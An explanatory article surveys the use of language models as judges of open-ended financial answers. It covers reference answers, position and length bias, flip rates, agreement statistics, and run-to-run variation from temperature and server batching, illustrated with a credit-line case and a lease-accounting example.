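# Using language models to grade open-ended financial answers: unstable scores, length and wording effects, and differences between judges

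## How a language model grades an open-ended financial answer

An LLM judge is a large language model that has been prompted or trained to grade answers from another system, called the candidate model. Researchers and financial firms use judges for open-ended answers, meaning free text that a program cannot grade by comparing it with a stored solution. Many financial questions need open-ended answers, since advice on a loan or a portfolio consists of a decision, the reasons for it and the risks.

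Take an invented case. A bank asks whether it should renew the €8 million credit line of a mid-sized exporter of machine parts. The file shows operating profit at three times the interest bill, and a single foreign buyer behind 40% of sales. One candidate model replies in 60 words: renew for twelve months at the same limit, because earnings cover the interest comfortably, but require credit insurance on the large buyer. Another candidate takes 400 words to reach the same decision, with the same condition and for the same reasons. Its extra text goes over the company's history, explains what a credit line is and puts everything under headings. A credit officer would act identically on either answer, so a judge of soundness should give them the same score. (If the bank wants the longer paper trail, the grading instructions ought to mention it.)

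### Why there is often nothing to match against

Exact match works when the question is "what is the exporter's interest cover?" and the stored solution is 3, but it doesn't work for the renewal question. A program looking for the word "renew" would pass an answer that recommends renewal because it falsely claims the company has no debt, and would fail one that recommends "extending the facility for a year". Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a solution written in advance, so "do not renew" overlaps heavily with "do renew". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that these measures depend on surface overlap and miss finer differences of meaning.

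A financial question may also have no single right answer to write down. The bank learns only over the following year or more whether the exporter repays, and even a default would not prove the renewal wrong, since a loan with a 2% chance of default fails one time in fifty. Several decisions are also defensible. For example, a careful lender could cut the line to €6 million and skip the insurance. The same problem arises in *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,400 questions about large US-listed companies, such as whether Microsoft was overvalued at a given date. Experts listed financial indicators sufficient to answer each question, but the benchmark uses overlap with that list only as a secondary diagnostic, because other evidence can support a defensible answer.

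Facts also go out of date. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on three enterprise finance tasks, measures accuracy only when the agent queries a company's own accounting system. The other two tasks are researching a company's performance and writing business briefs. For these, it instead checks whether the answer rests on cited sources, on the grounds that the truth can be subjective and can change quickly.

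Whether an answer is acceptable also depends on who is asking. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on the firm Prometeia's experience validating AI systems for financial institutions to describe answers that are correct but incomplete, concise but silent on risk, or helpful but against the institution's policy. A bank that has already reached its lending limit for machinery exporters, for example, would have to turn down the renewal that both candidates recommend. For regulated work, *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) tests separately from correctness whether the next step of the process can accept the output. A public benchmark applies one standard to every user, as *FinAutoRubric* (2026) observes, so it cannot grade an answer against a particular institution's rules.

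*Financial Intelligence and Reasoning Evaluation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one indication of how much financial work falls outside exact match. Its benchmark, FIRE, has 3,000 questions from business practice in banking, insurance, securities and related sectors, and 2,000 of them have no reference answer that a program can match.

### One grading call

Gu and colleagues write a grading call as

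$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material to grade, $C$ is the surrounding context, $\oplus$ joins them into one prompt, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that comes out. $P_{LLM}$ is a probability distribution over text. The judge produces its verdict one piece of a word at a time by drawing from that distribution, which is why the same prompt can yield different verdicts. A setting called temperature controls how freely it draws; at zero it takes the likeliest continuation each time.

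For the exporter, the prompt would contain these parts:

1. The task description, which assigns the role and names the qualities to weigh, for example "grade this credit recommendation for soundness and use of the evidence".
2. The question, often with the evidence needed to check the answer. Here that means the exporter's accounts and the list of its buyers.
3. The candidate model's answer.
4. A reference answer, if one exists.
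5. The rubric, a written scoring guide. It may describe each score level ("5: sound decision, main risk identified and covered") or list criteria worth points ("identifies the dependence on one buyer: 3 points"). The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met.
6. The output format, such as a short explanation followed by a number from 1 to 10.

The judge returns text, and an ordinary program extracts the score from it. Small choices in the prompt can affect that score. In the widely copied template for scoring a single answer from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge is told to give a score from 1 to 10 and to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities. A judge that follows those instructions may therefore favor the 400-word answer. The template also lacks the instruction, included in the paper's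 template for comparing two answers, not to let length influence the verdict.

Those two templates correspond to the two main ways of grading. In pointwise grading, the judge scores each exporter answer in a separate call. In pairwise grading, the judge sees both answers in one call and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected pairwise grading to pick up subtler differences and pointwise scores to shift more when the judge model changes. But pairwise grading requires many more calls as the number of candidate models grows. Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190 calls per question, while pointwise grading takes 20.

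In pairwise grading, a judge can also pick a winner when the two answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 29 general tasks, each with two good answers. The average pointwise scores of the paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet the judges often chose a winner. The two exporter answers are the sort of pair where this would happen.

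Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, typically the answer shown first. Some judges favour the second answer instead. In *BayesJudge* (2026), a general test on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second.

### Measuring agreement and change

The flip rate is the share of grading decisions that change when something irrelevant changes, or when the grading simply runs again. Studies compute it in different ways. Yagubyan repeats one comparison $N$ times and counts the verdicts outside the majority:

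$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{tie})}{N}$$

If a judge picks the longer exporter answer in 43 of 50 runs and the shorter in 7, the flip rate is 14%. The chance that two new runs disagree is higher, at about 24% (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A position flip rate is a different measure, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the two answers swap order. Flip rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies define the term the same way.

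For numerical scores, the mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and an expert's. If the judge gives three answers 4, 3 and 5 and the expert gives them 4, 4 and 3, the distances are 0, 1 and 2, and the error is 1 point. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1. Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order of the scores. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than the expert does has a correlation of 1 but a mean absolute error of 1 point, so it helps to see both measures.

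Cohen's kappa applies to categories such as "pass" and "fail". It subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose a judge and a credit expert each pass half of all answers. They would agree on 50% of answers by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

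Now suppose the judge and the expert each pass 90% of answers and again agree on 80%. Chance agreement is 82%, and kappa falls to about −0.11. The judge and the expert never fail the same answer. A bank that uses a judge to catch rare bad recommendations could not see this from the 80% agreement rate alone.

Published figures need the same care. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, partly on human preferences about general chat answers. On those preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time. The paper attributes the gap between these figures to chance agreement of about one third, but 84.9% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw percentage excludes pairs that humans called ties. The kappa probably includes them, in which case part of the gap comes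 from counting these close calls.

Agrawal and colleagues report a full set of these measures for finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human reviewer who could not see its scores each rated the same 48 answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For the average score per answer, the mean absolute error was 0.214 points and the Spearman correlation was 0.938. Of the 192 individual ratings, 76.6% matched exactly, and the weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.884. This is close agreement, but it comes from only one reviewer and 48 answers. The judge also scored relevance 0.31 points higher than the reviewer on average, which the high correlation would not have revealed.

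### Random variation and systematic bias

That extra 0.31 is a systematic bias, which shifts scores in the same direction on every run. If a judge gives the longer exporter answer an extra point for its headings, the average of a thousand runs still includes that point. Averaging does reduce random variation between runs. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of nine independent runs has a standard deviation of a third of a point.

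A control experiment in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested the effects of repetition and answer order separately. Four small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama-3.1-8B, each compared 100 pairs of general answers. Repeating the comparison in the same order changed no verdicts. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the model, an inconsistency that repetition alone would have missed.

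Norman and colleagues found the same combination on a larger scale. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, almost the maximum, but also the worst position bias of their 21 judges. Its bias was 0.192 on a measure where 0 is neutral and 0.5 means the same position always wins. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct verdicts, its kappa was only 0.289.

A useful judge must be consistent, but consistency is weak evidence that its grades are correct. A judge with no random variation or position bias might still take two points off both exporter answers, on every run and whichever answer comes first, for failing to demand collateral that the bank's policy does not require. Only a comparison with an expert's judgment or a verified fact would expose the error.

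### From MT-Bench to financial benchmarks

Earlier work had used language models as graders, but Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study in 2023. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on writing, reasoning, mathematics and other general subjects. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including them, the figures were 66% and 63%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, though that is a modest standard when two answers are close in quality.

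The paper's opening example shows why preference is a weak test of financial answers. A user asks how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. GPT-4 prefers the more detailed of two answers and calls it accurate. According to that answer, the purchases may push up interest rates on mortgages and car loans, but they usually push rates down. The preference may still have been right, because the other answer was repetitive and thin, but GPT-4 was wrong to call the preferred answer accurate.

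Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 as judges, and financial benchmarks now use the method in different ways. FinTradeBench averages the four scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sees the financial evidence but never the reference answer. In FORCE-Bench, GPT-5.2 gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit, for each of a series of statements about what a finance professional would expect. *ICBCBench* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to grade research reports on 100-point rubrics that financial experts drafted for each task. Zhang and colleagues considered general-purpose judges too unstable and trained their own scoring model. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), another financial test suite, describes judge scoring as a scalable compromise, not a full substitute for expert grading.

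Because so many judges, scales and instructions are in use, the two exporter answers could receive different scores for reasons unrelated to the lending decision. The judge may have no reference answer to check them against, and its scores may change from one run to the next. Length and headings may raise or lower a score, a reworded prompt may change the grading standard, and another judge model may reverse the ranking of the two answers.

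## Grading without a correct answer to compare against

When the prompt includes a reference answer, the judge mostly has to check whether the response gives the same figures and reaches the same conclusion. Without one, the judge must first work out the correct answer itself. If it can't, it has little to go on except how convincing the response sounds, and language models write incorrect financial answers as fluently as correct ones.

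### A worked example from lease accounting

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question on which this could easily happen. It concerns IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, under which a company normally records a leased asset on its balance sheet. For leases of up to 12 months, and for low-value items such as telephones, the company may use a simpler treatment and record the payments as an expense spread over the lease.

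Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on 31 March 2024 and $9,000 on 31 March 2025. The question is how the lease affects her accounts for the year ending 31 December 2023.

The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year. The lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense for the year is

$$\$10{,}500 \times \frac{9}{12} = \$7{,}875$$

Abigail has paid only $3,000 of this by December, so her accounts must also show an accrued expense of $7,875 − $3,000 = $4,875. An accrued expense is an amount she has used up but not yet paid for.

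A response might explain the low-value exemption correctly, note that Abigail paid $3,000 during 2023, and then report an expense of $3,000 with nothing owed at the year's end. Only the conclusion is wrong, but it understates the expense by 62%. A judge with the reference can compare the $3,000 with the correct $7,875, while a judge without the reference must know that the expense follows the period of use, regardless of when payments are made, and then calculate it.

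### Testing judges with five kinds of reference

Krumdick and four co-authors at the AI company Kensho measured how much this matters in a March 2025 paper, revised in April 2026. The lease question comes from their Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench), which has 80 conversations of two questions each. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and reference answers, spending about an hour on each.

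The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the general benchmark MT-Bench, along with their reference answers, which GPT-4 had written. Of these 40 answers, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a dropped minus sign. The researchers rewrote the references before using them.

Six candidate models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", with the financial analysts grading the BFF-Bench answers. The graders marked a response incorrect if it contained any error. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict and named the resulting collection of grades VERDICTS.

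Five of the six candidates then served as judges: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 7B and Yi 1.5 34B. Each judge could reason before answering, and the majority of five runs counted as its verdict. In pairwise grading, one response was always correct and the other incorrect. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. The researchers varied what the judge received as a reference:

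- nothing
- the judge's own answer to the question
- the correct reference written by a human
- a version of that reference, edited by a human to contain an error that changes the final answer
- a reference belonging to some other question, chosen at random

The judges had also been candidates, so the experts had already graded each judge's own answer to every question. This let the researchers separate the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts on pairwise grading, measured by Cohen's kappa.

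| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
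| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. Phi-4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. With a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.83, so it had graded them poorly mainly because it lacked the correct answer, not because they were harder to grade.

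Asking the judge to write its own reference first helped only when that reference was right. On the questions GPT-4o had failed, using its own answer as the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. A firm without an answer key faces this risk because it doesn't know which questions its judge gets wrong.

Giving the judge a correct reference mattered more than using a larger judge. In pointwise grading across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the much stronger GPT-4o without them. Rewording the grading prompt barely changed these results.

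Some of the benefit of the human reference comes from the experiment's design. The experts graded with the same reference and were told to treat it as correct, so a judge that received it had the same answer key they did. But this can't explain the drop from 0.78 to 0.30, because the judge had no reference in either case.

### Wrong references and a judge's own answers

The researchers compared reference types on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, pooling all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references edited to be wrong. References to unrelated questions gave 0.50, so judges did worse with a subtly wrong reference than with an irrelevant one. This makes sense because a judge that follows a reference of $3,000 for Abigail's lease will fail every response that says $7,875.

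GPT-4o sometimes did not follow an incorrect reference answer, even though the prompt said the reference was always correct. In one case, it graded Phi-4's explanation of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two American ways of saving for retirement, against a reference that had swapped the two definitions. GPT-4o wrote that the reference contained significant inaccuracies and correctly passed the response. The researchers saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

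A language model can write a good reference if humans check it. On the same questions, references written by GPT-4o and checked by humans gave a kappa of 0.61, fairly close to the 0.69 for human-written ones. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least verify the references, which is less work than writing them.

Even verified references can contain small errors. Another BFF-Bench example asks for the ratio of a $183,160,000 bond class to collateral worth $550,750,000. The reference answer is 33.24%, but the correct figure is 33.26%. This error did no harm because the graders' guidelines accepted small rounding differences, but a judge told to match every digit could fail a correct response.

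With every type of reference, the judges passed incorrect responses more often, on average, when they had written the responses themselves. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human reference narrowed it. General self-preference may play a part, but a simple explanation is that judges repeat their own mistakes. A model that charges Abigail $3,000 when answering the question will probably repeat the calculation when judging and find that the response agrees with it.

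### How far the result carries

The experts wrote BFF-Bench to have unambiguous answers. Many questions that firms put to a judge, such as whether to renew the exporter's credit line, don't have one, and no experiment of this kind can show how well a judge grades them. Even the lease question is less clear-cut than it looks. IFRS 16 permits the simpler treatment but does not require it, so a response that puts the telephones on the balance sheet could also comply with the standard. Under the grading guidelines, it would still count as incorrect for disagreeing with the reference. (The first question in that conversation does point towards the simpler treatment.)

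All five judges date from 2024, and current models can answer far more questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 68.1% of BFF-Bench correctly as a candidate, and without a reference answer it graded poorly on the roughly one-third it got wrong. For a judge that answered 95% correctly, that group would be only one question in twenty. But benchmark builders look for questions that current models get wrong, and a judge no stronger than the candidates will struggle to grade those questions.

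Newer tests, all outside finance, suggest that the problem persists. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (August 2026) relates a judge's reliability to the share of a model's repeated attempts at a question that are correct. Judges were worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones when few attempts had succeeded, even when they were given the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers each time. On open-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, judges improved as the share of correct attempts rose, but reached half of their improvement over the hardest questions only when 36.9% of attempts were correct. The paper interprets this as a sign that correct and incorrect explanations are harder to tell apart on hard questions. If so, a judge grading a hard financial question may be unable to work out the answer, and the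 wrong responses are also more convincing.

A judge that writes its own reference answer is still limited by what it knows. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that first answered the question graded best where their own answer was right, and a judge with a confident wrong answer penalised correct responses. The paper recommends the method mainly for judges that are already accurate in the subject. It also notes that judges are often better at recognising correct answers than at catching incorrect ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a similar finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

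### When the judge disagrees with the reference

GPT-4o was useful when it did not follow a wrong answer key, but the same behaviour is a fault when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested for this behaviour in January 2026 with 13 judges and four sets of general-knowledge questions. They replaced each correct reference with a different answer and instructed the judge to grade against it. For each question, the judge received one response that matched the new reference and one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

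On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges erred mostly by rejecting responses that matched the reference they were given. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the answer the judge would have given, which indicates that the judges could follow the instructions but were relying on their own knowledge. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not solve the problem.

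Random replacements are often absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper. Plausible replacements are closer to cases in finance, where a correct reference might be surprising because it reflects last week's interest rate or a bank's new lending policy. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 22.0 percentage points, depending on the question set.

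GPT-5 did much better, losing at most 2.8 points with random replacements and 1.3 with plausible ones. Reasoning may have helped. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions with random replacements, while its version trained to reason at length lost 13.8. Size alone does not explain the improvement, since some larger models in the test did worse than smaller ones. The older results are weak evidence of how a current model will behave, so a firm that grades against its own policies should check whether its judge follows a reference that contradicts common practice.

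The reference can also be too narrow. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that comparison with stored answers can miss correct responses that are less specific or cover only some of several valid answers. For the exporter, if the reference recommends credit insurance, a judge might fail a response that sensibly proposes a smaller credit line instead.

### Giving the judge dated evidence

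Another option is to give the judge the relevant facts and let it assess any answer they support. In FinTradeBench, Agrawal and colleagues give their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 70,000 characters of evidence from company filings and stock-market data instead of a reference answer. Each question has a cutoff date, and the evidence includes nothing published later. Without the cutoff, a judge could penalise a view of a share that was reasonable in July because of how the price moved in September.

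One of the questions is whether Nvidia's pullback in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. The share price did not pull back that month, but three of four leading models answered as if it had and recommended buying. A judge without price data could easily make the same mistake, because a well-argued case for buying after a fall reads like good advice. Including the July prices in the judge's prompt makes it possible to detect the false premise.

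The judge also has to see the same evidence for every answer to a question. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models answer better after retrieving documents. They built one evidence package per question and graded the answers with and without retrieval against it. If the judge had seen only the documents behind each answer, the answers with retrieval would have had more material to support their claims.

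Two answers from GPT-5.4-mini show the effect. The model was asked whether Apple or Netflix generated more cash per dollar of assets in the third quarter of 2025. Apple generated about 8.4 cents and Netflix about 4.6. Without retrieval, the model correctly chose Apple and scored 4.5 out of 5. With retrieval, it divided a 2025 cash flow by Apple's 2023 assets, did not choose a company, and scored 2.5. The judge identified the mismatched years, but 4.5 was a generous score for an answer that cited no figures for the quarter.

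The researchers fixed the judge's prompt and scoring rules before the comparison with a human reviewer on 48 answers described in the previous section. They also hid from the reviewer which model had written each answer. Agreement was highest on factual accuracy, where 83.3% of ratings matched exactly and none differed by more than one point. On relevance, 68.8% matched.

The 48 answers formed 24 pairs, and the reviewer also chose the better answer in each pair or called it a tie. The judge agreed in all 15 cases where the reviewer had a preference, but it gave equal scores in only two of the nine ties. It seems good at recognising clear differences in quality but too likely to score similar answers differently. Since the researchers chose pairs with both large and small differences in score, agreement could be lower on a set of answers of similar quality.

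Evidence can supply facts the judge lacks, but the judge must still find the figures that matter and draw the right conclusion from them. In another part of the FinTradeBench study, all seven candidate models scored higher, by 0.17 to 0.65 points, when they received only the indicators an expert had selected than when they had to pick them out of a larger set. A judge that reads a long evidence package may also have trouble picking out the relevant figures. For the exporter's loan, it could confirm the interest cover and the dependence on one buyer, but it would still have to use judgment to decide whether those facts justify renewal.

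### Errors that judges miss even with the source in front of them

Long, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FINLFQA*, gave their judge, GPT-4o, both the quarterly reports of two companies and the correct answer to a question about them. On 50 responses, its overall scores had a correlation of 0.853 with those of annotators with a finance background. The correlation was above 0.8 for accuracy and for numerical correctness, but only 0.630 for whether the reports supported every claim. A reference answer helps less with that last task because the judge has to check each claim against the reports.

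On the same benchmark, GPT-4o judged answers from eight models, including its own, and gave its own the highest average score, 13.7 out of 15. A simple program found only 58% of the numbers from the correct answers in GPT-4o's responses, even though it allowed for rounding and different units. Some of the missing numbers may have been intermediate steps that a good answer can leave out, but the gap is wide enough that the judge's score alone would be poor evidence that the figures are right.

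In *Auditing the Evaluators*, Masid, Assis and colleagues (2026) took 72 commentaries that experts had written in Portuguese about 35 companies and funds, most of them Brazilian, and altered each in seven ways. The changes ranged from ones that should matter a great deal to an investor, such as replacing one company's name with another's, to ones that should matter little, such as replacing words with synonyms. Six open models classified each altered text as good or bad and looked for errors in its facts, names, figures and writing. The models had the original commentary to compare with, so their task was easier than grading without a reference.

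The table shows how many of the 72 altered commentaries each judge called good, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Company names replaced | Synonyms substituted | Sentences reordered | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 2 | 43 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 47 | 48 | 61 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 27 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 22 | 5 | 30 | 3 |
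| Phi-4 14B | 16 | 1 | 45 | 0 |

Taken together, the judges passed about a third of the texts with wrong company names but only 15% of those with synonyms. DeepSeek-R1 8B passed most texts whatever was wrong with them. The other five rejected clumsy writing more often than fluent sentences about the wrong company, even though naming the wrong company is the worse error in a commentary meant to inform investors.

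The synonym result needs some caution because the replacements were automatic and occasionally changed the meaning. In one text, the mining company Vale, whose name also means "valley", became "Baixada", or "lowland". The texts also seem to have been changed more than intended. The researchers aimed to change 5% of the words in half of the sentences, which should leave most word sequences intact, but the synonym versions scored just 0.19 on BLEU, the word-overlap measure, against 0.92 for the versions with new company names. Many of these synonym versions may have read badly enough to deserve rejection. The result for wrong company names is stronger, because those texts were almost identical to the originals and the judges had the correct names in front of them.

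The six judges were fairly small models, and a current leading model would probably catch more of these substitutions. But a firm does not need a judge to catch such errors. A program can compare every company name with the original filing or recalculate Abigail's $7,875, and it will get the same result each time. Payzun and colleagues argue that in financial validation a judge should work alongside deterministic checks and expert review, and should not be treated as a source of truth. The judge would then grade only the parts of an answer that no program can check. When graders strongly disagree on those parts, Payzun and colleagues would send them to an expert instead of averaging the scores.

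## Different scores for the same answer on repeated runs

If the bank submits the 60-word exporter recommendation twice with the same rubric and settings, the judge may give it 7 out of 10 on one run and 8 on the next, even with the right evidence in its prompt. The scores can differ because the judge samples its words at random, the provider's servers introduce tiny numerical differences, and the answer is close to the line between two scores.

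### Sampling and temperature

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a raw score $z_i$. The temperature $T$ determines how these scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge about to write its grade for the exporter answer has a 55% chance of writing 7 and a 45% chance of writing 8 at temperature 1. Two runs would disagree about half the time. At temperature 0.5 the chance of a 7 rises to 60%, and at zero the judge always writes 7. Most judges write an explanation before the grade, so runs can also diverge there. An explanation that opens with praise for the credit insurance is more likely to end in an 8 than one that opens with the missing figures.

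Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times each at temperature 0.7, and 11 of them also scored a smaller set at temperature zero.

Lowering the temperature is no longer always possible. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5, so a firm whose code still requests temperature zero may unknowingly be getting ordinary sampling. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, notes that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only with reasoning switched off, and that Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3 models.

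### Why scores can still vary at temperature zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, a program computes $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition, but it computes $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1.

A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server, so it can change even when the bank sends the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason that temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs.

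These differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the output only when the two most likely continuations are nearly tied. But a long text gives many chances for a near-tie. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

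When the researchers fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix lengthened a test job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar method, which can also reproduce outputs above temperature zero by fixing the random seed. A bank that runs the judge on its own servers can use these methods to make grades reproducible, which helps with an audit.

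### Answers near a boundary

The short exporter answer includes a request for credit insurance on the large buyer but doesn't mention that this buyer accounts for 40% of sales. A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether it meets the criterion "identifies the dependence on one buyer", so a slight change in the judge's reasoning could change the score by 3 points.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows in a general test that such cases produce most of the instability. The judge, Jev, returns a probability that an answer meets a criterion. When Jev graded a set of chemistry answers five times, that probability changed at least slightly for at least 64% of items, but only about 3% of verdicts ever changed. Every item whose verdict changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. For the exporter, stating in the criterion whether an implied mention counts would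 probably help more than repeated grading.

### How often verdicts change

In Yagubyan's June 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1, and the flip rate averaged 13.6%. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 28% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one of them. (A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.) But the median task had a flip rate of 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, and about half of the tasks accounted for roughly 90% of the flips.

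At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical and batching effects. Position bias could be another cause, because the two answers appeared in random order in the main experiment and seem to have done so in the temperature-zero runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% even with no random variation in its choices, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 50% on one task at temperature zero.

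A single run gave the same verdict as the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Agreement rose to about 90% with three runs and 95% with 11. On the 15 least stable tasks, it reached only 90% even with 15 runs. These figures measure stability, not correctness, because the 50-run majority is only the judge's most common verdict.

Frohn's April 2026 study for Khan Academy found much less variation. The judges read 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics, and marked 2,100 criteria as met or not met. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, for agreement among seven repeated calls at temperature 1. The other columns give Cohen's kappa for agreement with the majority of three human raters.

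| Judge | Agreement among seven calls | Agreement with humans: one call, temperature 0 | One call, temperature 1 | Majority of seven calls, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Across panels of three, five and seven calls, agreement between the calls (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. Seven votes cost seven times as much as one and improved agreement with humans by at most 0.013, which was not statistically significant.

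The two smallest judges did markedly worse at temperature zero. This is surprising because their repeated calls at temperature 1 agreed closely, so the most likely wording, which temperature zero selects, should have led to similar verdicts. Some other difference between the runs may be responsible. A firm should still check its judge's accuracy at temperature zero before adopting that setting for consistency.

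Several differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so many comparisons were close. Frohn's judges were newer models and answered yes-or-no questions about student responses that averaged about 20 words per conversation, with notes and examples for each criterion.

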